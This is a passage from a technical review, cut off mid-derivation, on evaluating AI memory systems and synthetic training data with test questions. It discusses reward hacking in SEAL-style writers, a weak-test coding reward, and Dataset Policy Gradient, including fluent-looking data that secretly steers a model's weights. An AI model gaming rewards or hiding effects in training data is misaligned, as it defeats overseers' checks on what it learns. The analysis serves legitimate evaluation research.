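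Memory systems designed for conversation often do badly on other kinds of material. Zhao and colleagues tested such systems on their agent logs, using 2,496 questions that annotators wrote. The memory design from *Mem-α* scored 31%, while the same underlying model scored 52% when it read as much of the raw log as would fit in its context window. They ran the design with a 32-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to write memories, so the result concerns the structure of the memory and not the trained writer. In a smaller example, Mem0, a popular memory tool, extracted four facts from a short text in which a man called John describes his job, his dog and his liking for pizza, but none from a 15-turn log of an agent moving around a house. Its instructions favour facts that belong in a user profile.

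Zhao and colleagues also separated the information lost in writing notes from the information lost in searching them. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, a reader given exactly the turns it needed answered 46% of questions correctly. When they replaced those turns with notes written by the memory system MemoryBank, accuracy fell to 27%. Search played no part in that drop. Their own system, AMA-Agent, records which action caused which change and can also search by keyword. It scored 57% on the agent logs, 11 points above the next-best memory system. AMA-Agent was not trained on questions, so its results on other benchmarks can show whether the design carries over, but not whether a trained writer overfits.

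Their most useful evidence comes from connecting six memory systems to the same agent and comparing its task success with each system's question score. The correlation was 0.96 in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, and 0.98 in Spider2, where the agent writes database queries. These results are encouraging for question-based scoring, although they come from only six systems. In TextWorld, four of the systems scored between 11.6% and 13.9% on the questions, while the agent using them completed between 27.5% and 37.5% of the tasks, so the question scores hardly distinguished these four.

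None of these six systems had trained on the questions, and the correlation may not hold for systems that have. To check this, researchers would have to train a writer on one set of questions and measure how well it does at tasks as its score rises.

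## Synthetic training data rewarded by test scores

A model trained on a text can't look at it while answering, as an agent can with its memory notes, and has to rely on what training left in its weights. Developers use such training to teach a model new material. A writer model turns the source into restatements, exercises or questions with answers, a reader model trains on them, and a test measures what the reader learned. Some researchers now use the test score to reward the writer.

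### Two loops

This arrangement puts one training process inside another. Let $\theta$ be the reader's weights and $a$ a training text that the writer produced from the bridge report. The inner loop trains the reader on the text:

$$\theta' = \text{Train}(\theta, a)$$

The trained reader then answers the probes without seeing the report or the training text. The outer loop uses the reader's score to adjust the writer, which produces new texts. Within a round, a fresh copy of the reader is trained on each candidate text, so the scores are comparable.

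Training on a text that contains a fact does not guarantee that the reader can answer a question about it, contrary to the assumption in the counting model. A reader that trains on one sentence about the 26-tonne safe load may be unable to recall the figure later, while ten differently worded sentences about it may be enough. The writer can therefore favour some facts by restating them more often than others, and a check that every fact appears in the training text would not detect this.

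A poor training set can also make the reader forget things it already knew, which a poor summary can't do. If the training set is about one bridge, the reader may forget facts about another, and the score won't fall unless a probe covers the other bridge.

### Notes that a model trains on

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind called SEAL. It prompts Qwen2.5-7B to list implications of a Wikipedia passage from SQuAD. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the list, then answers the SQuAD questions about the passage without the passage in its context.

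GRPO made the outer loop unstable, so the researchers used a simpler rule. In each of two rounds, the writer produces five sets of notes on each of 50 passages. The system trains and tests the reader three times on each set and averages the scores. The writer then learns to imitate the highest-scoring set for each passage. A round needs 750 training runs and takes about six hours on two H100 GPUs.

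This rule rewards the highest-scoring notes, however small their lead. Passages in the test set have about five questions each, and if the training passages are similar, a single answer could decide which notes win. Averaging three runs reduces the effect of chance in training, but not in SQuAD's selection of questions, because all three runs use the same ones. However, the writer is trained to imitate winners from 50 passages at once, so it is unlikely to learn a quirk that helped with only one of them.

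The final test used 200 other passages with 974 questions. In one version the reader trained on a single passage at a time, and in the other it trained on all 200 together:

| What the reader trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
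| The passage and its own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The passage contains the answers, yet training on it alone hardly helped, so wording and repetition matter a great deal. The 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1 in the first column, about seven questions, is too small to show which notes were better. Reinforcement learning added 7.3 points in the first column and 2.8 in the second. With 200 passages, the reader trained on five sets of notes per passage, and the extra variety may have supplied some of what a single set from the untrained model lacked.

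The result can't come from item-level overfitting to the training questions, because the test used new passages and questions, and the writer sees only the passage when it writes. Type-level overfitting is still possible because all the questions came from SQuAD, where answers are short phrases from the passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the writer quickly settled on a style that breaks passages into "easily learnable atomic facts". That style suits SQuAD, but it might not help a reader explain an argument or compare two causes. Asking such questions about the same 200 passages would be a useful further test.

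Some of the improvement may also come from length. In one example in the paper, the notes became much longer during reinforcement learning, and the reward charges nothing for length. The researchers therefore tried other instructions:

| Instruction to the writer | Before | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Make a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Make a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
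| Rewrite the passage in a few ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Asking for a long list, without any training, did better than two rounds of training with the original instruction. Training still improved the results for every instruction, but the long list gained only 2.5 points, less than the "roughly 6 to 11" the paper claims for every instruction. The question-and-answer format gained the most. It started lowest and so had the most room to improve, but the writer may also have learned to produce questions like those in SQuAD. Comparing its questions from before and after training with SQuAD's would help separate these explanations.

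Reinforcement learning here rewards the writer only for the reader's accuracy on questions about the current passage. When Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on a sequence of passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually fell. The reward does not penalize notes that erase older knowledge, and the researchers suggest adding such a penalty.

"Self-Adapting Language Models", the paper that introduced SEAL, notes that the method needs a set of questions for each training passage, and proposes that the model could write its own while the passage is still in view. This would let SEAL train on any text, but a model that overlooks part of a passage when taking notes might overlook the same part when writing the questions.

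### Eight puzzles

SEAL's other experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles where the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. Here the writer chooses settings rather than composing text. It decides how to create extra examples, for instance by rotating or resizing the grids, and sets training details such as the learning rate. The reader, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trains on the examples and then attempts a new grid.

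After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of the writer's choices led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before it. Without any training on the examples, the reader solved none of the puzzles. But the study used only 11 training puzzles and eight test puzzles, with five attempts at each test puzzle, so these percentages represent 29 and 8 successes out of 40. The evidence is even weaker because attempts at the same puzzle aren't independent.

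The researchers had also selected puzzles that this small model could solve with good settings. It solved all eight with one configuration chosen by humans, so a writer could do well by learning one good configuration and using it for every puzzle. The experiment shows that test scores can teach a writer to choose better settings. It provides very little evidence about how many ARC puzzles SEAL could solve, or whether the writer adapts its choices to each one.

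### Letting the model write the instructions

The differences between SEAL's prompts suggest that a writer might gain more from choosing its own instructions than from getting better at following a fixed one. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*. The model invents a template with an instruction for turning any passage into training text and the settings for training on that text. It then applies the template to SQuAD passages as in SEAL. In a second variant, the model also sees an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far.

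For comparison, the study used SEAL's "Implications" and "Rewrite" instructions as fixed templates. It left the original passage out of the training text in all four conditions so that any improvement had to come from what the model wrote.

In each round, the model proposed five templates and used each of them three times on the same 50 passages. For each passage, the selection rule discarded templates that did not improve the reader's accuracy and kept the two with the highest average accuracy. The model then learned to reproduce those templates and the best training text from each. The table gives accuracy on 200 other passages, with 95% margins of mostly about three points. Round 0 is before any training of the writer:

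| Round | "Implications" | "Rewrite" | Own templates | Own templates with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The best result came from "Rewrite" before the writer had learned anything from the scores. At its peak, the archive variant came within about five points of that result, although its archive had contained the "Rewrite" instruction from the start. The variant's 4.4% in round 0 came from a template whose learning rate was high enough to badly damage the reader.

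Accuracy with "Rewrite" fell on new passages and also on the 50 training passages, where it went from 49.6% to 43.3%. Overfitting could explain the first drop, but it would normally raise the score on the training passages. Cheong and colleagues suggest that long rewrites risk distorting facts, so selection favours short, safe ones, and the writer gradually learns to leave more out. The rewrites did become shorter. If this explanation is right, the selection rule lowered scores on the same measure it used to select, because training on the best text from each batch taught the writer a habit that made its average text worse.

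The variant without an archive scored about ten points higher on the training passages than on new ones, 35.9% against 26.3%. That gap existed in round 0, before any training, so overfitting can't have caused it. It more likely exists because the training figure averages five templates, while the figure for new passages depends on one.

The selection rule caused a different problem. All 50 passages share the same five templates, so a template that is only slightly better than the others can score highest on most passages and make up most of what the model learns from. By round 4, the templates within a round were nearly identical. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, their similarity rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. Without the archive, the model settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, which seem poorly suited to SQuAD's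 factual questions. Selecting by test score therefore doesn't guarantee templates that suit even the test, because the model may stop exploring before it finds them.

### A reward for each text

SEAL scores one set of notes at a time, which is practical when each set is short. A large training set may contain 100,000 texts, and a single test score does not show which of them helped. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) solves this with Dataset Policy Gradient, a method that gives every text its own reward.

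The method attaches a weight $w_i$ to each text $x_i$, so that the reader trains on the loss

$$\sum_i w_i\, \ell(\phi, x_i)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reader's weights and $\ell$ measures how badly the reader predicts the text. Every $w_i$ is 1, so the weights don't change the training. Their purpose is to let the researchers calculate how the final result would have changed if the reader had paid slightly more attention to a particular text. If $\Phi$ is the score of the trained reader, the reward for text $i$ is

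$$r_i = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1}$$

Suppose that counting one text 1% more heavily would raise the score by 0.0002. Its reward is the derivative, 0.0002/0.01 = 0.02, and a text that lowers the score gets a negative reward. Working backwards through the training run gives the rewards for all the texts without repeating the run for each one. GRPO then uses the rewards to train the generator. The score has to be *differentiable*, meaning that it changes smoothly with the reader's weights, so it can be the probability of a correct answer but not a count of correct answers.

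Thrush and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, these rewards push the generator in nearly the same direction as rewarding whole training sets would. The proof assumes that the reader trains by stochastic gradient descent, but in the experiments the technique worked reliably only when the reader trained with Adam, a more elaborate method that the proof doesn't cover.

The generator's instruction was always to rephrase Wikipedia articles. It never mentioned the targets, and some of these were deliberately strange:

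| Target | Result | Sample texts |
|---|---|---|
| A QR code in the signs of 441 weight changes in GPT-2, an older language model | A scannable code, in the only run | The opening of a biography |
| The number 67, drawn in the same way with 42 weight changes | A perfect image, on the second attempt | Mostly ordinary rephrasings, with some odd slips |
| Smaller weights in GPT-2's output layer | A slight reduction | Gibberish |
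| Better prediction of short stories in German, Spanish, French or Italian | The generator switched to the right language | For Spanish, dialogue between fictional characters |
| Better prediction of one 32-character identifier | The generator printed the identifier | The identifier, followed by an unrelated maths problem |

Rewarding each text with the score of the whole set did not reliably teach the generator any of the languages or any part of the identifier.

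### Can a person spot the fit by reading?

An engineer can look for inserted answers in a one-page summary and compare the page with the report. The "67" experiment suggests that this may not work for a training set. Its last sample is a fluent profile of a German rally co-driver, with no sign of a number in another model's weights. About 98,000 such texts together produced the 42 weight changes, so no single text had to contain a message that a person could find.

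Reading the data does catch cruder cases, such as the gibberish and the identifier. In the Spanish experiment, one article was about an Armenian politician, but by the end of training the generator's "rephrasing" was a story about someone called Fátima that did not mention him. The reward depended on predicting stories, so it did not favour keeping the article's facts.

But even obvious features of a text, such as its language, can be a poor guide to how training on it will affect a model. Before extra training, Llama 3.2 Instruct had a perplexity (lower is better) of 204 on Spanish stories that the generator's reward had not used. Training on texts from the successful generator reduced this to 31. Texts from the version that used stochastic gradient descent reduced it to 54, although that generator had not learned to write in Spanish. Ordinary rephrasings raised it slightly, to 218. The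 non-Spanish texts may have helped by imitating the style of the stories, but Thrush and colleagues do not establish the reason.

None of these experiments used a set of questions about a source as the target, so they do not show that data tuned to an exam would look ordinary. They do mean that ordinary-looking data is only weak evidence that its generator was not tuned. A buyer of training data would learn more from how the seller produced it, including which scores the seller used to select texts or train the generator.

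### Comparing generators with fixed tests

Automatic measures of text quality do not solve this problem either. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures with the results of training models on the data. Existing quality and diversity scores either predicted those results in only a few areas, or went with better results for some subjects and models and worse results for others. The benchmark therefore also scores data generators directly, by how well a model performs after training on their output.

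Each generator receives the same raw material, mostly from textbooks, in six areas: mathematics, science, medicine, law, finance and general text. The generator turns it into questions and answers, and a model trains on these together with Dolly-15k, a general set of instructions and responses. The model is then scored on existing tests in the same area. A model trained only on Dolly-15k is the baseline.

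Adding the synthetic data often lowered test scores, whether the data came from simple prompts, fixed workflows or AI agents. This was true for both of the models that the researchers trained. Some gains were large, though. In finance, the researchers' own agent raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B by nearly 20 points over the baseline. No type of generator was best in every area.

Several parts of this design help keep the results general. Every generator works from the same books, so none can win by finding sources that resemble the test. Using more than one model makes it harder to win with data that suits only one of them, and testing in six areas makes a narrow trick less useful. But the tests are fixed, so a developer who revises the generator after each result can still overfit the data to them. Liang and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say their score's usefulness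 depends on tests that cover an area's core skills and are independent of the sources.

The researchers also offer a score that requires no training and measures how closely the numerical representations of a data set's texts match those of a reference set for the subject. Its correlation with test results exceeded 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine, so it accounted for roughly half of the variation or more. The score could be a sensible way to choose among existing data sets. Using it to reward a generator would be riskier, because the generator could raise it by imitating the reference set's style and topics, including its omissions.

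Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, warn about this kind of steering. Benchmarks cover a subject incompletely, often contain wrong answers, and over-represent some topics. A generator optimised for one benchmark can therefore learn its "specific quirks" instead of the subject. Their system, Simula, starts from a description of the subject and has a model divide it into a tree of topics and subtopics. It then samples from the tree and writes examples to match.

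As supporting evidence, they had a model assign 1,000 examples from each data set to places in these trees. The real benchmark data almost always covered less of the tree than Simula's data did. This fits the claim that benchmarks miss parts of a subject, but the comparison favours Simula, whose examples came from the same trees. The trees were also incomplete for subjects without a fixed natural classification, where they contained on average 78% of what experts had included in their own trees. Coverage alone doesn't show that optimising for a benchmark causes overfitting.

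Their training experiments provide better evidence, although the researchers did not design them for this purpose. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on data for five benchmarks, after removing examples that closely matched test questions. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, training on 64,000 examples from the most complex 40% of the data gave accuracy about ten points higher than training on the same number from the least complex 40%. On LEXam, a set of law exam questions, only the least complex data improved accuracy as the amount grew. The model that generated the data answered 57% of LEXam's questions correctly, so many of its answers to complex legal questions were probably wrong. A developer who tuned the generator on GSM8k alone would learn to ask for more complex examples, and doing the same for law would make the data worse.

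## Held-out and freshly written questions

The usual check for overfitting is to ask questions that were not used to produce the text. A *held-out probe* is a question that the developer does not use for writing, training or selection. A *fresh probe* is a question written only after the text is finished. Either can still resemble the questions already used so closely that an overfitted text passes.

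### Four ways to hold questions out

Suppose a developer has tuned the bridge summary to the question "How far short of its design load is the bridge?" A new question can differ from it in four ways, listed here from the weakest test to the strongest:

| What is new | Example | What a failure can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "By how many tonnes does the safe load fall below the design load?" | An answer tied to one phrasing |
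| The question, but not the facts behind it | "What is the current safe load?" | Answer insertion |
| The facts | "Which bearing has seized?" | Item-level overfitting, where the text omits what the old questions did not cover |
| The type of question, or its author | "Why did the inspectors advise against a temporary repair?", from an engineer | Type-level overfitting |

Rewording the questions reveals little overfitting in a summary, because a reader that finds "the bridge is 14 tonnes short" there can answer either version. Rewording is more useful for synthetic training data, because a reader trained on questions and answers may have learned a reply to one particular wording of a question, and a paraphrase can expose this.

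The question about the safe load detects the inserted answer, as in the question-swap test, but a summary that gave only the two loads would pass. Questions about other facts are needed to show that the summary omits the rest of the report.

Those other facts may still be of the kind that the writer has learned to keep, so the developer also needs questions about causes, comparisons or reasons. Questions from a different author help because every author has habits. Switching to another language model may not be enough, since all three model families in *Self-Study Reconsidered* generated questions about the meaningless residue in their documents. An engineer who has to plan the repairs is a better source of questions.

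A lower score on new questions doesn't prove overfitting, because the new questions may be harder. To check this, the developer can score a second summary on both sets of questions, one of the same length from a writer that saw neither set. Suppose the tuned summary scores 0.9 on the old questions and 0.5 on the new ones, while the second summary scores 0.6 and 0.5. The new questions are then harder by about 0.1, and tuning accounts for the other 0.3 of the tuned summary's drop.

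### Questions that share evidence

Questions held out from a benchmark at random may rely on the same facts as the remaining questions. Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, note that many LoCoMo questions depend on the same remarks in a conversation. Of the 1,527 questions they used, 739 needed at least one remark that an earlier question had also needed. A system could therefore do well on nearly half of the questions just by learning which remarks come up often.

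Their system, AMIE, changes how easily an agent finds its notes and leaves the notes themselves alone. After each question, it picks some of the notes that the search returned and lowers their priority in later searches, so that other notes can take their places. If AMIE has picked a note $n$ times, it multiplies the note's relevance score by

$$1 - \lambda\,\frac{n}{n+\kappa}$$

In the tests with BM25, a standard keyword search, $\lambda$ was 0.5 and $\kappa$ was 3, so a note that AMIE had picked three times lost a quarter of its score. One version picks every note that the search returns. Another uses a language model to identify the irrelevant ones, and a third trains that model to imitate a stronger model's judgements.

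The table shows how much each version changed the share of the needed remarks that the search found, in percentage points. MemoryOS is an existing memory system with its own search:

| Search | Notes that lose priority | Evidence new to this question (788 questions) | Evidence an earlier question needed (739 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | All returned notes | +2.06 | +0.86 |
| BM25 | Those the model picks | +1.14 | +1.41 |
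| BM25 | Those the trained model picks | +0.86 | +1.31 |
| MemoryOS | All returned notes | +0.76 | +0.44 |
| MemoryOS | Those the model picks | +0.97 | +0.85 |
| MemoryOS | Those the trained model picks | 0.00 | +0.37 |

The trained model gained an average of 0.18 points on MemoryOS, but all of the gain came from questions whose evidence had come up before, which the average alone would not show. Only four of the twelve figures in the table have 95% intervals that exclude zero, so the table better supports splitting results this way than the claim that AMIE overfits.

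The version that picks every returned note did better on new evidence. Hu and colleagues' count of how often earlier searches had already returned each question's evidence suggests why. For most questions, the evidence faced strong competition from other notes that earlier searches had returned. Among these questions, BM25 with this version found 5.33 points more of the evidence when no earlier search had returned it, but 4.16 points less when earlier searches had returned it at least ten times. The latter group had only 46 questions, and by then AMIE had repeatedly lowered the priority of notes that were still useful. Across all questions, the gain was 1.48 points.

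The same study split LoCoMo questions by category. AMIE adjusted its priorities using questions from one category, then was tested on later questions about the same conversation. It found 2.16 points more of the evidence with priorities learned from the matching category than with priorities learned from a different one. In a control that split the questions into odd and even, the difference was 0.52 points, which could easily be chance. This is mild evidence that what a system learns from one type of question works less well on other types, although AMIE had learned only how to rank notes, not how to write them.

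LoCoMo also supplied the training examples for the trained version, so Hu and colleagues do not treat its LoCoMo results as independent evidence. They finalized that version before testing it on two other benchmarks, GroupMem and MemBench, where it improved the answers with all five search systems they tried.

### How many fresh questions are enough?

If a reader using the artifact would fail a share $f$ of all possible questions, one randomly chosen question misses the problem with probability $1-f$. All $m$ independent questions miss it with probability $(1-f)^m$, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

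$$1-(1-f)^m$$

| Share of questions that fail | Fresh questions | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 64% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 0.5% (one fact in 200) | 59 | 26% |
| 0.5% (one fact in 200) | 598 | 95% |

Twenty correct answers in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an artifact that fails almost 14% of questions.

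Gaps are expected in a one-page summary of a long report, and they are easy to find. If the summary has room for 40 of 200 facts, two random questions will find a gap 96% of the time. The formula is more useful for content that must not be missing. Suppose the report contains 20 safety warnings and the summary leaves out one. That warning is 0.5% of the 200 facts but 5% of the warnings, so a developer who asks only about warnings needs 59 random questions instead of 598 for a 95% chance of finding the gap. Random questions often repeat each other, and a developer with a complete list of the warnings could avoid this by asking about each one once. A generator trained to search for gaps would also need fewer questions if it found missing content more often than chance.

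Like the earlier bounds, the formula assumes that the questions are independent and come from the same pool as users' questions. If the generator never produces questions about warnings, adding more of its questions will not reveal a missing warning.

Held-out questions also become less reliable when a developer keeps using them to choose between texts. In the counting model, picking the best of fifty random summaries doubled the probe score, and the gain would be no more real if those probes were called "held-out". *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers an algorithm that allows many checks against the same held-out data without overfitting to it. Roughly, it compares each result on the working data with the result on the held-out data, and gives out a deliberately noisy version of the held-out result only when the two differ a lot. *The Generic Holdout*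 (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses this protection covers grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. For arbitrary questions, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that no computationally efficient method can do much better than that kind of scaling. A developer with a few dozen probes can more simply write new ones after the last choice and use them once.

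### A narrow reward and a held-out test

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured what happens when a model's training reward is based on too few tests, using computer programs instead of summaries. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and some wrong programs pass them all. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise.

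Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on 250 exercises. The two arms differed only in whether the original tests or the extra tests determined the reward, and each ran with five random seeds. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both arms on 292 exercises that neither had trained on. Zhang had preregistered the main comparison, publicly fixing the method and the criterion before seeing the data. The criterion was whether the arm trained on the original tests could be as much as 1.5 points worse.

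After 400 training steps, that arm had collected 8.37 points more reward than the other. On the held-out exercises it scored 0.20 points lower, with an upper limit of 0.75 points at 95% confidence. Both arms scored 2.3 to 2.9 points higher than the untrained model on the held-out MBPP exercises. The extra reward therefore came with no measured difference in ability, although five seeds are too few to detect a small one reliably.

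The original tests had passed many incorrect programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed those tests but failed the extra ones, and judged 48% of them wrong. The others failed for reasons such as time limits or mistakes in the extra tests, so the larger set of tests was also imperfect.

Training doesn't seem to have taught the model to exploit the weak tests. Among rewarded programs, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already produced most of the same wrong outputs. This is probably because GRPO gives a wrong program that passes the weak tests the same advantage as a correct program in its group, so the reward doesn't favor the wrong one.

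Zhang also preregistered a test of whether the problem would grow with longer training. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, were trained for 800 steps with three seeds each. Neither showed a rise in the share of groups where every rewarded program failed the extra tests. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time. Both models were trained on the same 250 exercises as before, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a wider range of tasks.

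Developers should also measure a model trained to write summaries or notes on sources it has not trained on, because the training reward can rise without a matching gain in ability. The reassuring result is harder to apply to summaries. A correct program passes both sets of tests, so learning to pass three tests does not make it harder to pass the other 105, but each fact a summary includes to answer a scoring question leaves less room for other facts.

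A length penalty also changes the comparison within a GRPO group. If a lenient judge accepts answers based on "trouble with a bearing", training without the penalty does not favor that vague note over a precise one, just as it did not favor the wrong program. With the penalty, the vague note scores higher because it is shorter.

It also doesn't help much that the bad habits existed before training, because the shortcuts in *Thinking as Compression* were common at the start too, and most traces used them when no rule penalised them. Zhang's experiment also includes nothing like revising a single summary against fixed questions. Unlike a trained model, which can attempt new exercises, a finished summary can't add a fact needed to answer a new question.

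### Are the new questions any good?

A fresh question can have a wrong reference answer, give away its own answer or be about something the source never mentions. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) tested how well generated questions can stand in for human-written ones. They had language models write new questions about passages from 12 existing question sets, then compared other models' scores on the new and human-written questions.

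For multiple-choice questions from a mix of generators, the two rankings of models had a correlation of 0.91. For open-ended questions, which are closer to what people ask about a summary, it was only 0.61. The choice of generator mattered a great deal:

| Generator of open-ended questions | Agreement with human questions on ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.85 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.68 |
| Mix of generators | 0.61 |
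| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.42 |

Even a high correlation would not show that the questions cover a source well, because questions that left out every safety warning could still rank models by general ability. The study did not test whether the questions rank summaries correctly, which a developer who scores summaries needs to know.

Some generators wrote very long questions, which tended to be easier. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the added detail helps the model find the answer. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on the multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4.1-mini. When the reader has only a summary to work from, a detailed question can also supply a fact that the summary may have left out, such as "the seized north-east bearing".

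In a separate test with textbooks, the two researchers checked 120 generated questions by hand. In 111 of them the question was sound and the answer correct, and in 104 the source fully supported both. The 7.5% error rate matters when a developer is looking for a single failure. If every faulty question counts against the artifact, even a perfect artifact would show at least one failure in 20 questions 79% of the time, so someone has to read the failures before concluding that anything is missing.

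Questions that the reader can answer without the source cause the opposite error, because the reader can get them right even when the notes omit the answer. In the experiments with AMIE, a reader with no notes scored 0 on LoCoMo, 18% on GroupMem and 48% on MemBench, which is multiple-choice. If the reader could answer 48% of questions whatever the notes contained, 59 questions would detect a 5% failure rate 79% of the time instead of 95%.

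A model may be able to answer even a recently written question from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that a model's broad knowledge can cover the facts behind a question that never appeared in its training data. Checks for overlapping text will miss such cases. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tests for them more directly by having six leading models guess the answers to questions about documents without seeing the documents. It separates yes-or-no and two-option questions from the rest to estimate the effect of luck, which accounted for about 3% of the questions.

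*LastingBench* (2025) adds a check that keeps the source but changes the question to contradict the original. A model that still gives the original answer is probably relying on memory. *MemoReason* (2026) changes the source instead, replacing the content of Wikipedia excerpts with fictitious details while keeping the text's structure. A developer could do the same before the writer starts work. If the report now gives the safe load as 31 tonnes and the reader answers 26, the answer did not come from the summary.

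Faulty questions are especially common among those that no system can answer. Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, compared memory systems on HaluMem, a benchmark of long conversations. They looked closely at the two categories with the lowest scores, which involve facts that change and answers that combine several facts. All five methods failed 97 of the 173 questions, including a method that had the conversation itself to read. The researchers sorted the 97 by cause:

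| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The methods got the content wrong | 53% |
| The evidence cited by the benchmark does not fully support the reference answer | 34% |
| A method gave the reference answer word for word, but the judge marked it wrong | 11% |
| Every method declined to answer | 2% |

These figures overstate the fault rate of the whole benchmark, because questions that everyone fails are more likely to be faulty. The researchers were also testing their own system, which gave them some incentive to blame the questions. Still, the finding matters for anyone who uses shared failures as evidence of missing content.

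The judge also penalized long answers. Of the answers it marked as hallucinations, 14.4% contained at least 80% of the reference answer's content along with extra true details. Fang and colleagues found that it also treated refusals inconsistently. On questions about things the conversation never mentioned, about a fifth of the "hallucination" verdicts against their own system were for correctly declining to answer, while the judge accepted nearly identical refusals from a text-based system. The LoCoMo judge that Penfield Labs tested was far too lenient with vague answers, so replacing one judge with another can change the direction of the error without removing it.

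A developer can filter out many bad questions automatically by keeping only those that a reader answers correctly with the full source and incorrectly with no text. However, this also removes sound but difficult questions. On HaluMem, the filter would have discarded all 97 of the shared failures, about half of which were genuine mistakes by the memory systems.

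## Question generators that search for gaps

Finding one warning that is missing from a summary can take many random questions. A model that compares the summary with the original report could ask about the warning at once, and the writer could then put it back. Scoring becomes a game between two models, in which a *questioner* looks for probes that the artifact fails and the writer revises the artifact in response.

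### The value of the game

In the earlier counting model, the report has $N$ equally useful facts and the summary has room for $k$ of them. Suppose the questioner names one fact, and the writer scores 1 if the summary contains it and 0 otherwise. If the writer has to settle on one summary and the questioner can read it, the writer always scores 0, even if only one fact in 200 is missing.

Revising the summary doesn't help once it has reached its length limit. The writer drops one fact to make room for the missing one, and the questioner then asks about the dropped fact, in a cycle that could continue forever.

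The writer can do better by choosing the summary at random, so that the questioner has to pick a fact without knowing which summary it will face. With three facts and room for two, there are three possible summaries, and each fact appears in two of them. A writer that picks one of the three at random therefore answers any question with probability 2/3. In general, the probability is

$$\frac{\binom{N-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}} = \frac{k}{N}$$

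The writer can't guarantee more than this, because no summary has an expected score above $k/N$ when the questioner picks a fact at random. The most the writer can guarantee therefore equals the limit the questioner can impose, and this figure is the *value* of the game. For the bridge report, it is 40/200, or 20%.

The writer can reach this value without choosing from every possible summary. It could divide the 200 facts among five summaries of 40 and pick one at random. But whoever receives that summary still lacks 160 facts, and giving them all five would just make the artifact longer. Random choice makes more sense for synthetic training data, where the reader may be able to train on all five texts.

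The guarantee also gives every fact equal weight, whether it is the load limit or the colour of the handrail. In the earlier example, where 20 facts account for half of users' questions, the best single summary answers 55.6% of all users' questions and the random mix answers 20%. The best single summary contains all the important facts, so a questioner can find gaps only among the minor ones. If every failure earns the same reward, training will teach the questioner to ask about trivia and push the writer to make room for it.

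A developer therefore has to limit the questions to important content or weight each failure by its importance. If a failure on one of the 20 important facts counted nine times as much as any other failure, the best random mix would include each of those facts about 90% of the time and answer 51% of users' questions.

### Raising the weight of failed questions

A standard procedure called *multiplicative weights* finds a good mix of artifacts for any fixed list of $K$ questions. It gives each question a weight, starting at 1, and repeats three steps:

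1. The writer produces the artifact $a_t$ with the highest weighted average score on the $K$ questions.
2. The reader answers all $K$ questions from that artifact, and question $j$ gets a mark $s_j(a_t)$ between 0 and 1.
3. Each question's weight rises according to how badly the reader did on it:

$$w_{t+1}(j) = w_t(j)\, e^{\eta\,(1 - s_j(a_t))}$$

With $\eta = 0.4$, a complete failure raises a question's weight by 49%, and a perfect answer leaves it unchanged. Suppose there are three questions about different facts, each with a starting weight of 1, and the artifact has room for only one fact. In round one the writer includes fact A, so the weights of B and C rise to 1.49. In round two it includes B, so C rises to 2.23 and A to 1.49. In round three it includes C, which brings all three weights to 2.23, and the cycle repeats. Each fact appears in one third of the artifacts, and one third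 is the value of this game.

The proof for the general case has two parts. In every round, the writer's best artifact has a weighted score of at least the game's value $v$, because no choice of weights can hold the best response below $v$. The second part is a known property of the weighting rule: over $T$ rounds, the average weighted score exceeds the average score on any single question by at most $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$, if $\eta$ is $\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$. Together these give, for every question $j$,

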